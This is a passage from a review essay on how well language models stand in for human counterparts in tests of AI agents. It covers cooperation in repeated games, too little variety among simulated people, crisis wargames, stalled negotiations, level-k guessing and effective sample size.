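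Disputes in ordinary language are harder to compare, because models can resemble people in some respects and not in others. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compared human disputes with simulated ones in which the models had matching personality profiles. GPT-4.1 came closest to people in its wording and expression of anger, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest in strategy, but gaps remained for every model. A simulated person who sounds convincingly angry may still accept terms that an angry person would reject.

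### How widely cooperation varies between models

The strongest evidence against a general claim that simulated people are too cooperative is that models behave very differently from one another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The ten cooperation games included prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this in advance. Affonso replaced words such as "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters to make the choices less suggestive.

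Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, and its two smaller Haiku models cooperated close to 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. But the models performed fairly similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning.

How these rates compare with people's is less clear. Affonso cites an average human cooperation rate of about 37%, but that figure comes from single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the human data that Gao and Raffo used, the rate with a fixed partner was 56.1%. Gemini 3 Flash looks much too cooperative compared with the 37% figure and about right compared with the 56.1% figure, though the games behind the higher figure were not designed to match Affonso's either.

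The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen played one another and simple fixed strategies, while nine leading models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Because a model's cooperation rate depends on its opponent, the exact gap between 1.5% and 71.5% is unreliable.

But the opponents' behavior can't explain most of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at least 99% of the time in the first round, before it had seen any of its partner's moves, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. After a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

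### Why a high cooperation rate need not inflate scores

Claude Opus 4.6 was a very cooperative model, but it cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a partner defected, so an agent couldn't exploit it for long. Affonso's rates give a rough idea of what two simple agents would earn in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs against counterparts that behaved like these models. The calculation assumes that the counterpart's choice depends only on the agent's previous move, and it uses rates pooled over several games.

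| Counterpart behaves like | Agent always defects | Agent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 16 points | about 28 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | about 10 points | about 1 point |

The agent that always defects scored 50 points against the simulated person who always cooperates. It would earn 14 against strict tit-for-tat, so the Claude-like counterpart inflates its score by only about two points. Unconditional cooperation inflates a defector's score, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates mainly with partners who cooperate. If real people also reciprocate, the GPT-5 Nano counterpart would distort the results more, because it would make a reliable cooperator look like the worst agent in the test.

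Claude Opus 4.6 seems too cooperative at the end of a game. It still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. According to Affonso, people's rates in the last round typically settle between 10% and 20%. If an agent and its counterpart cooperated for nine rounds and the agent then defected, the agent would earn an average of 30.3 points if the counterpart cooperated at Claude's rate in the last round, and 28.6 if it cooperated at a human rate of 15%. Claude's extra cooperation would therefore inflate the agent's score by only 1.7 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite fault. It cooperated in more than half of its games in the ninth round and in none in the tenth.

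Affonso also describes three Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, because they cooperated less than 3% of the time after a partner defected. This low rate doesn't establish that they hold grudges, because tit-for-tat never cooperates immediately after a defection either, yet it resumes cooperating as soon as its partner has cooperated again. To identify a lasting grudge, a researcher has to look at what happens after the partner returns to cooperation, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4. Anwar and Georgalos found that GPT-5.2 often punished a defection until the game ended, which is better evidence that some newer models also play unforgivingly.

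### Newer models and models that reason

Newer models can be more or less cooperative than their predecessors. Among OpenAI's Mini models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash. A test builder therefore can't assume that results for one model hold for its successor.

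One proposed explanation for falling cooperation is that newer models reason at length before answering, which makes them more likely to notice the immediate gain from defecting. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without built-in reasoning across several economic games. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish players who broke cooperative norms. In a public goods game, such models would be more likely to keep their own money while benefiting from everyone else's contributions.

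Affonso's results suggest that reasoning alone doesn't have this effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its ordinary version and 26.5% in its thinking version. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point. Comparing two versions of one model comes close to isolating reasoning, whereas separately trained models can differ in many other ways. But there are only two such pairs, and both involve smaller models. Across all 25 models, a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was.

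### Which form of the claim survives

How often a model cooperates in a dilemma is a poor guide to how it bargains. One of Affonso's negotiation games asks two players to name the share of a sum they want, and pays them only if the two shares add up to no more than the total. Claude models asked for 32% to 41%. They would be easy to bargain with, since an agent that knew its counterpart would ask for 41% could safely take 59%. Yet in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, the Claude models offered 40% to 50%, close to the human average of 40%. Among the models that played one another, demands didn't rise or fall with the rate of cooperation.

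These experiments also differ from tests that use simulated people, because neither measured what models do when asked to act as a particular person. Qian and colleagues told their models to make money, and Affonso's models simply played a game. Affonso planned to test personality prompts and cover stories but did not run those conditions at scale.

Such instructions can make a difference. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated people in public goods games, three-party bargaining with private values and a version of the money-request game. Giving the model a profile with one well-chosen trait, scored from earlier participants' behavior, brought its results closer to those of new participants than giving it no profile. But profiles taken from one type of game sometimes made simulations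 of another type worse than using no profile. So a test builder who makes a simulator less generous in one game can't assume it will behave realistically in another.

Some language models from 2025 and early 2026 cooperate much less than people do, and some of the most cooperative ones retaliate quickly, so the general claim that language models are too cooperative to stand in for people is wrong for models of that period. The claim is better supported for bargaining. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away more than people did in the chip game, either because they were agreeable or because they calculated poorly, and the Claude models' low demands also support the claim. In repeated dilemmas, the clearest sign of excess cooperation is that the larger Claude models cooperate in the final round, which has only a modest effect on scores.

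None of these results shows how often a simulated person would accept a very low offer from a tested agent, and that rate decides the ranking in the 100-unit example. If people accept an offer of 10 with probability 0.3 and an offer of 40 with probability 0.95, a simulator that accepts the offer of 40 at the correct rate can accept the offer of 10 up to 63% of the time before it wrongly ranks A above B.

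## Evidence that simulated people are too alike

Simulated people can accept an offer of 10 exactly as often as real people do and still give a wrong measure of an agent's skill, because the overall rate doesn't capture differences between people. Suppose 30% of real people always accept an offer of 10 and the other 70% never do. An agent that makes the offer up to three times to each person gets a deal with 30% of them. If the simulated people are identical and each accepts any given offer with a probability of 0.3, the same agent gets a deal with 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, because someone who refuses the first offer may accept a later one.

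Variety between people is separate from variety within one person over time, and a simulator can have too little of one and too much of the other. Strategic tests also need variety in how interactions end. Real negotiations can end in a quick deal, a late and grudging one, or a walkout.

Simulated people can behave in varied ways and still mostly reach the same ending, because an ending depends on many moves in a row. Suppose a negotiation lasts up to 15 turns and ends in a deal as soon as someone accepts an offer. If the chance of that is 10% on each turn, 79% of negotiations end in a deal. If it is 1%, only 14% do, and if it is 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. The simulated parties could want different things, change tactics from turn to turn and word every message differently, but if that chance stayed close to zero, nearly all their negotiations would fail. Since the tested agent's score usually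 comes from the ending, a skilled negotiator and a clumsy one would score about the same.

### Survey answers with too little spread

Most of the evidence on variety between simulated people comes from surveys. In *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024), GPT-3.5 answered questions from the European Social Survey as a man or woman with a given birth year and country. On one question, the simulated women's average was close to the real women's, but their answers hardly varied. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but in the tests by Huang and colleagues, the standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's answers was still only about half that of people's.

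Simulated people are too alike partly because persona prompts leave out most of what makes people differ. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that the model cannot distinguish two people with the same demographic profile. The variance of people's answers is the variance between profile averages plus the average variance within profiles. Suppose, for illustration, that age, sex and income explain 10% of the variance in what people would pay for a lamp. A model that gives every buyer the average answer for their profile then reproduces 10% of the variance. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the model's is about 32% of the human figure.

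More detailed profiles help to some extent. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, found that simulated people built from survey answers varied more on all four of its scales than those built from demographics alone. But the largest test of detailed profiles had disappointing results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin", a simulated copy of that person. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes.

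| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins reproduce which people answer higher than others. Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers raised the correlation, but it stayed low, and the twins were no more accurate than with 14 demographic facts, within the margin of error. Their answers still varied less than people's. Peng and colleagues tested only one way of building twins, so another method might do better.

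A simulator can also flatten a group, making its members seem more alike than they are. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, asked open-ended questions of 3,200 people and of four models from 2023 that played people with the same identities. They covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability, and collected 100 answers from each source for each identity. The models flattened the groups, and some of their personas sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. For example, when GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision, it kept bringing up eyesight in response to a question about immigration. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, reduced the flattening but didn't remove it.

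Simulated people may also be too consistent with themselves. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several recent studies in which a simulated person's answers to different questions are more consistent with one another than a real person's. If the same holds in bargaining, a tested agent could learn more from a simulated buyer's first offer than from a human's, because a simulated buyer who opens tough would be more likely to stay tough.

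### Crisis games with experts

Unlike survey respondents, who answer alone, players in a crisis game have to react to events and usually to teammates. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played such a game in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a stand-off between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the team set rules for using a new AI-guided weapon. Before the second, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan a response. There were 21 possible actions across both moves.

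GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. For each simulated team, a single model received descriptions of six players, wrote their discussion and stated their decisions. Each set-up had 80 simulated games. GPT-3.5's teams chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the human rates. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

These counts overstate how well the models matched people, since a difference can be real without being statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, if about half the teams choose an action, the human and simulated rates could differ by as much as 18 percentage points without reaching significance. The oldest model had the most matches, so a more capable model was not a better stand-in here.

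The most direct evidence on variety comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who described everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or everyone as an "aggressive sociopath". With all three models, this made no significant difference to the team's choices in either move. Nor did changes to the players' age, gender or professional background. A test builder could therefore have written many different characters for these models and still got teams that made much the same choices.

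Players in the simulated discussions also made short statements, rarely disagreed and mostly ignored one another's arguments, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion didn't change this, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5.

A fair objection is that one model wrote all six parts, including the pacifist's, whereas in a service test a separate model plays only the simulated customer. Lamparth and colleagues leave open whether separate models would behave less alike. All three models are also several generations old, so the study is more useful as history than as a guide to current models.

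The study also shows how a team's first move related to its second. The table gives the share of teams that acted aggressively in the second move.

| Teams | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Among teams that began with restraint, about a third of the human teams avoided aggression in the second move, compared with one in seven GPT-4o teams. Most GPT-4o teams were aggressive in the second move however they began. The share of initially restrained human teams that turned aggressive, 65%, has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the gap between humans and models is suggestive for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but means little for GPT-4.

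### Later crisis games

Newer comparisons with people are less systematic. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries. In the scenario, Norway found a Russian drilling platform in its waters near Svalbard, and the game covered the next 24 hours in five turns. The attachés and outside experts on Russia found the model's moves coherent and its use of deniable pressure realistic. But it escalated in small, even steps, sometimes apparently regardless of what NATO did, whereas the experts said Russia swings between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action.

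This is a lack of variety over time, but the prompt was partly responsible. It penalised escalation, and it adjusted the influence of Russian ministries by only 0.1 when NATO used force or diplomatic protests grew. It also didn't describe Vladimir Putin's temperament or appetite for risk. No human team played Russia, so the evidence is expert opinion about a single game.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of students at US universities. In four crisis simulations, each group played a government or other organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from menus of three to six options. The models picked the same option as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, and 16% to 33% of the time in the second round, which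 three of the simulations had.

A random pick from menus of that size would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, so the second-round agreement is close to chance. But some of the drop may be because the models had less information. The students heard the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asks a model for both rounds in a single reply.

Solopova and colleagues also measured whether the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 among the models and 0.39 with the students included. That difference is too small to be strong evidence. Judging by the number of decisions, it seems that only one student group played each role. If so, the study can't show how much human groups differ from one another, which is needed to judge whether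 the models vary less than people do.

### Negotiations that never end in a deal

Andric designed his regulation negotiations to study how they end. In two of the three scenarios, one with a divided industry and one with a united industry, an authority and four other parties bargain over limits on banks' trading. In the third, they decide whose power is cut first in an electricity emergency. Every prompt states that the authority will settle any issues still open after turn 15.

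A fixed program, not a model acting as judge, classified each negotiation's ending from the last ten moves. It recorded a compromise if at least 30% of those moves were concessions and at least two parties made them. It recorded a consensus if at least 80% were concessions or support and nobody held out in the final round. Otherwise, it recorded no agreement.

Andric ran four models (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2) 15 times in each scenario under up to three conditions. The first used a plain prompt. The second turned on the model's built-in reasoning, which GPT-4.1 lacks. In the third, reasoning was off or at the provider's setting for that condition, and each party kept a private notebook with headings for its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its view of its opponents, and the open issues.

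| Condition | Negotiations | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 180 | 1 |
| Built-in reasoning | 135 | 0 |
| Structured notebook | 180 | 141 |

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 responded with a counterproposal on every turn of all 45 negotiations. Anyone checking for variety would have noticed this, but DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning would have passed the same check. In the electricity scenario, its parties softened their positions in 14 of 15 negotiations, and no two negotiations followed the same sequence of moves, yet all 15 ended without agreement. Andric read the closing turns to see whether the program had missed any deals and found that in each case one party was still rejecting another's core demand.

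### What broke the pattern, and what didn't

The notebook might have worked only because it let the models write more, so Andric gave the plain-prompt models the same space. None of those 90 negotiations ended in agreement. Notebooks with other headings, a blank private scratchpad, and a ready-made summary of who had softened and how much time was left didn't help either. Changing the temperature didn't change how the negotiations ended. When DeepSeek V3.2 had more room to reason, two of its 45 negotiations ended in agreement. Only the notebook on the state of the bargaining, which the model had to write itself, made agreement common.

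Another possible explanation is that holding out was sensible, because the authority would settle everything in the end and waiting carried no penalty. To test this, Andric wrote simple programs that followed textbook bargaining strategies and had them play the divided-industry scenario under the same rules.

| Strategy | Agreements in 15 negotiations |
|---|---|
| Concedes more often as the deadline approaches | 14 |
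| The same, with some random moves | 13 |
| A mixture of strategies | 13 |
| Supports a deal once others have softened enough | 7 |
| Concedes mainly after somebody else has | 0 |
| Never concedes | 0 |

The deadline strategy concedes on turn t with probability (t/15)^β, so a party with a higher β tends to hold out longer. With β = 1, the chance of conceding is 33% on turn 5 and 67% on turn 10, compared with 4% and 30% with β = 3. Programs using this strategy made deals because some party conceded without waiting for the others. The programs that waited for others to concede softened their positions in two-thirds of their negotiations but never reached a deal, much like DeepSeek V3.2.

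So agreement was possible, but that doesn't prove people would have reached it, and nobody ran the negotiations with human players. Andric instead compares the models with rates from other research. People reject about 16% of offers in ultimatum games, and about a third of real negotiated rulemakings in the US reach full consensus. If all 15 negotiations fail, a standard 95% lower bound on the true failure rate is 15/(15 + 1.96²), or about 80%. For all 135 negotiations with reasoning, the bound is 97%.

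Those comparisons are loose. Rejecting an ultimatum costs a person money, but holding out in Andric's game carries no penalty. If two-thirds of real rulemakings fall short of full consensus, an 80% failure rate in a game with a penalty-free fallback isn't obviously inhuman. A rate above 97% is much harder to believe, though a group of people who all waited for someone else to concede might also fail to agree. Andric presents the test as a way to reject implausible simulators, and passing it doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

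Adding the notebook creates the opposite problem. Gemini went from no agreements in 45 negotiations to 43, nearly all of them compromises. A builder could produce any agreement rate by using the notebook in only some runs, but the outcome of a negotiation would then depend mostly on which prompt was used and very little on what the tested agent did.

Andric distinguishes a sampler, which reproduces the spread of human behaviour, from a solver, which looks for the best move. This distinction helps explain why extra reasoning may not make simulated people more varied. Quantal response, a common model of imperfect human choice, makes the difference precise. In its simplest form, a person accepts a deal that would gain them g dollars with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λg)), where λ measures how precisely they follow their interests. With λ = 0.1, they accept a gain of $10 about 73% of the time and a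 gain of $1 about 52% of the time. A good sampler has to reproduce these errors, including their higher frequency when less is at stake. As λ grows, both acceptance rates approach 100%, which is how a solver behaves.

GPT-5.2's constant counterproposals look like a solver's fixed policy, but Andric didn't measure whether they were good moves. His results show that switching on reasoning did not make these models better samplers, but they leave open whether skill at finding good moves makes a model a worse sampler.

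### How many people a thousand runs are worth

Simulated people who are too alike also make a test look more precise than it is, because extra runs don't remove an error that every run shares. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In the paper's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

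The size of the problem depends on how strongly results correlate. Suppose each simulated result is the human average, plus an error that every run of the model shares, plus a deviation of its own. Let r be the share of the total variance that comes from the shared error, which is also the correlation between any two runs. If each result has variance s², the average of n results has variance

s² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

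The average of m independent people has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent people who would provide the same precision:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 runs and r = 0.2, m is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. We would then learn about as much about people from a thousand simulated negotiations as from five negotiations with randomly chosen humans.

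| Runs | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

However many runs there are, m never exceeds 1/r. Once r is 0.2, going from 100 runs to 1,000 adds almost nothing.

The formula assumes that all pairs of runs are equally correlated, but two runs with the same persona prompt will probably resemble each other more than two runs with different ones. The formula also assumes that simulated results vary as much as human ones overall, and that the shared error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. If most models err in the same direction, for example by conceding too much when they bargain, even an estimate of five people is too high.

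The value of 0.2 is an illustration. A builder needs human data to measure the true value, because an error that affects every run of a model equally doesn't show up in the differences between runs. The correlation of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues report measures how closely each twin tracks its own human, which is a different quantity, but their study does offer a rough check from surveys. The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.352 human standard deviations. Peng and colleagues consider this about as accurate as asking ten people, though the twins had more than 1,700 participants to copy.

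Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Suppose ten models are run 100 times each, and runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.2. The thousand runs give about as much information as 48 people if runs of different models are uncorrelated, but only about as much as 9 if those runs have a correlation of 0.1.

All these figures concern the score of a single agent. The same runs may be more useful for ranking two agents, because an error that raises both scores equally doesn't change their order.

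## How simulated people reason, and how predictable they are

Errors in how simulated people reason seldom affect all agents equally, so they can change the agents' ranking as well as their scores. An agent that names a price, bids in an auction or calls a bluff has to judge how far ahead the other party has thought. If simulated people think further ahead than real ones, the test favours agents that overestimate how far ahead real people think.

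### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Economists study this kind of judgment with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The right guess depends on what the others guess.

Level-k reasoning is a model of how people approach such games. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and level-0 guesses average about 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and so guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. The Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, because nobody can then gain by changing their own guess.

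People stop well short of the equilibrium guess of 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, undergraduates' first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody guessed 0. That average combines many guesses between 22 and 33 with a smaller group at 50 and above.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The researchers told each model that its opponents were undergraduates and that it had the same abilities and education as those students. They collected 50 answers from each model. The models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, with a mean of 15.6. On the level-k scale, 15.6 is nearly three steps down from 50, while the human average is less than one step down. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gives the models' average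 as around 18, but Alekseenko and colleagues don't report that figure.

Suppose two agents each play in a crowd so large that their own guesses hardly move the average. Agent A expects sophisticated opponents and guesses 10, while Agent B expects ordinary people and guesses 24.

| Crowd | Average guess | Winning number | A misses by | B misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five models | 15.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 13.6 |
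| People | 36.7 | 24.5 | 14.5 | 0.5 |

B understands people better but loses the test. A would still win with Teo's figure of 18, which would make the models' winning number 12. A would also win if the crowd were made up of copies of any one of the five models, since the winning number would be between about 2 and 15. If some of the simulated crowd guessed like these models and the rest guessed like people, A would win once more than 53% guessed like the models.

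### How firm the gap is

The gap depends on the model and the prompt. Alekseenko and colleagues also ran Llama models of several sizes (measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) on Nagel's game, with the target set at either two-thirds or half of the average.

| Players | Target is two-thirds of the average | Target is half the average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 27.1 |
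| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 38.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 34.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 17.7 | 20.8 |

The smallest model in the table comes within two points of people in the two-thirds game, but it then guesses higher when the target falls, which makes no strategic sense. A test builder who checked only one version of the game would have approved it. The 70-billion model is close to people in both versions, so a model of middling ability can be a better stand-in than a larger one, at least on averages. (Alekseenko and colleagues don't report how much these models' answers varied.)

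The wording of the prompt also affects the guesses. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o Mini's average in the two-thirds game was 33.5, well above anything the five models produced with the original wording. Describing the players differently had a large effect on every model except GPT-4o Mini. In a 24-player game, the models averaged between 0.4 and 19 when the prompt described players with high scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz whose questions invite a wrong first answer. For players with low scores, the averages were between 23 and 30. People with high scores also guess lower, so the models moved in the right direction. A builder could use such descriptions to bring the average guess closer to the human one.

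Older models reasoned less deeply than people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50 in a three-player version of the game. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* likewise placed its simulated players between level 0 and level 1, below people. The claim that models reason more deeply than people therefore applies only to certain models from 2024 and 2025 in one famous game.

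Even those models are not clearly more rational. With only two players, the lower number always wins because two-thirds of the average is closer to it, so guessing 0 is never worse than any other guess. In an earlier experiment, about 10% of undergraduates and 37% of the audiences at economics and psychology conferences chose 0. Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' explanations for their two-player guesses, and it found none that gave this argument. The models guess low because they repeat the two-thirds step several times, which the argument makes unnecessary.

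### Expecting too much of people

A low guess can reveal what a player believes about others. A player who is trying to win in a large crowd and guesses g must expect an average of about 1.5 × g. A guess of 15.6 fits an expected average of 23.4, but people's actual average is 36.7. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

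That reading assumes the models formed a belief and best-responded to it. They might instead have been following a familiar argument from writing about the game, which appears in many textbooks. Asking each model to predict the average as well as make a guess would help distinguish these explanations. The original players also competed for prizes, whereas the models' prompts mentioned no payoff.

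A test can miss this error when the tested agent and the simulated people run on similar models. If both guess as though everyone were at level 2 or 3, the agent's expectation is correct inside the test, so it scores well and the results give no sign that it will misjudge real people. Huang and colleagues avoid this in *BehaviorBench* by having models play against recorded guesses from people on the online platform MobLab. They note that most earlier tests based on economic games had models play one another.

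### The money-request game

In the game that Gao and colleagues used, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the game to make levels of reasoning easy to identify. Asking for 20 is level 0, because it is the most a player can get without thinking about the opponent. Asking for 19 is the best response to 20, so it is level 1, and each further step down adds a level. People typically choose 17, which is level 3.

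In this game's equilibrium, players randomize. A player who asks for x earns, on average, x + 20 × (the probability that the other asks for x + 1). Asking for 20 always earns 20, so for 19 to be just as good, the other player must ask for 20 with probability 1/20. For 18 to be as good, the other must ask for 19 with probability 2/20, and so on. The equilibrium probabilities are 5% on 20, 10% on 19, 15% on 18, 20% on 17 and 25% each on 16 and 15. A player at equilibrium would therefore ask for 19 or 20 only 15% of the time, but the more advanced models that Gao and colleagues tested in early 2024 usually asked for one of those two amounts. Models of that period seemed to reason at least as many levels deep as people in the guessing game, but two fewer levels than people in this game.

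Gao and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the guessing game from published text, since they could usually recite its instructions but almost never those of the money-request game. This explanation is plausible, but reasoning at different depths in different games doesn't by itself show that a player is a machine, because human experiments have found that a person's level in one family of games doesn't reliably carry over to another.

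The models' own explanations suggest less flattering reasons for their choices. Claude 3 Opus's stated reason for picking a high number was fairness to the other player. Both Claude models sometimes misstated the rule, giving the bonus to whoever asked for one shekel more. GPT-4's stated reason for asking for 19 was a dislike of losses, but it asked for the same amount in a version that fixes the cost of choosing any number below 20. People's requests didn't change much in that version either. In another version, which also pays the bonus to someone who asks for 20 when the other player asks for 11, people's requests shifted towards 19, but those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus still didn't change.

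Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models' choices more human:

| Change | Effect on the models' choices |
|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or adding encouragement | Little change in the largest models, and no closer to people in the smaller ones |
| Personas built from 143 Americans' demographic details | No more varied and no more human |
| Three worked examples of answers | Choices clustered around whichever numbers the examples used |
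| Giving the model Arad and Rubinstein's paper to consult | Closer to people, but still clearly different |
| Further training of GPT-4o on the 108 human choices | No statistically detectable difference from people |

The success in the last row is narrow, because GPT-4o learned to reproduce the same 108 answers the researchers then compared it with. The result doesn't show how it would behave in a game it hadn't seen. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of human experiments, gave varied answers in this game, but not in the same proportions as people did. All these models are now old, but the effect of the worked examples still matters to anyone who writes sample dialogue into a persona prompt, because the simulated person may copy it.

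### What temperature can and cannot add

Test builders often raise the temperature to get more varied answers. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score z and picks it with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If a model guesses 33 nine times in ten and 22 otherwise at T = 1, it guesses 33 about 84% of the time at T = 1.3 and 99% of the time at T = 0.5. Temperature changes the odds among answers that were already likely, without making some simulated people shallow thinkers and others deep ones.

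Teo tested this with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, across 360 combinations of six model sizes, five temperatures, two degrees of numerical compression, three prompt wordings, and versions with and without training to follow instructions. The paper is a working draft by an independent researcher. It covers only one model family, and the largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have.

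In the guessing game, each model's answers clustered at one or two numbers. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 (100 × 2/3 × 2/3) at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3. An agent playing against many copies of this model could guess 29.6 and win every time. Compression usually made no difference, but the 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when stored at four bits per number and about 44.5 at eight, so replacing a simulator with a more compressed copy may greatly change how the simulated people play.

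Teo also ran a public goods game in which four players receive 20 tokens each per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group receives 1.6. Higher temperatures widened the spread of first-round contributions, but none of the 360 settings reproduced the distribution among 96 people who had played the game in St. Gallen. One measure of the mismatch is the largest gap between the share of models and the share of people who gave a particular amount or less. For each model size, this gap averaged between 40 and 52 percentage points.

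Combining different settings came closer to the human spread than raising the temperature of one. On Teo's measure of relative spread, a single setting scored 0.109, a pool of varied settings 0.179, and people 0.200. But matching the overall spread doesn't ensure the right share of players at each depth of reasoning, and those shares determine which guess wins.

### Contributions that don't fall

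In repeated public goods games, people typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less over time. In the St. Gallen data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The Qwen models' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, averaged over the settings for each model size. Contributions did fall in a few settings of the 3-billion-parameter model, but more slowly than people's did.

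If three counterparts each contribute 10 tokens in every round, an agent receives 12 tokens a round from their contributions. If their contributions start at 10 and fall by 0.91 a round, the agent receives an average of about 7.1 tokens a round over ten rounds. The flat simulator therefore inflates the agent's score by about 4.9 tokens a round, whether the agent is selfish or generous, as long as the counterparts ignore what the agent does.

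Many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. In human experiments, such players raise their contribution by 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each token added to the others' average. Teo asked the models how much they would give if the others gave various amounts. For each token added to the others' average, the 1.5-billion model gave about 0.2 tokens more and the 7-billion model about 0.3 more. The 32-billion model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, depending on temperature, which is close to the human range.

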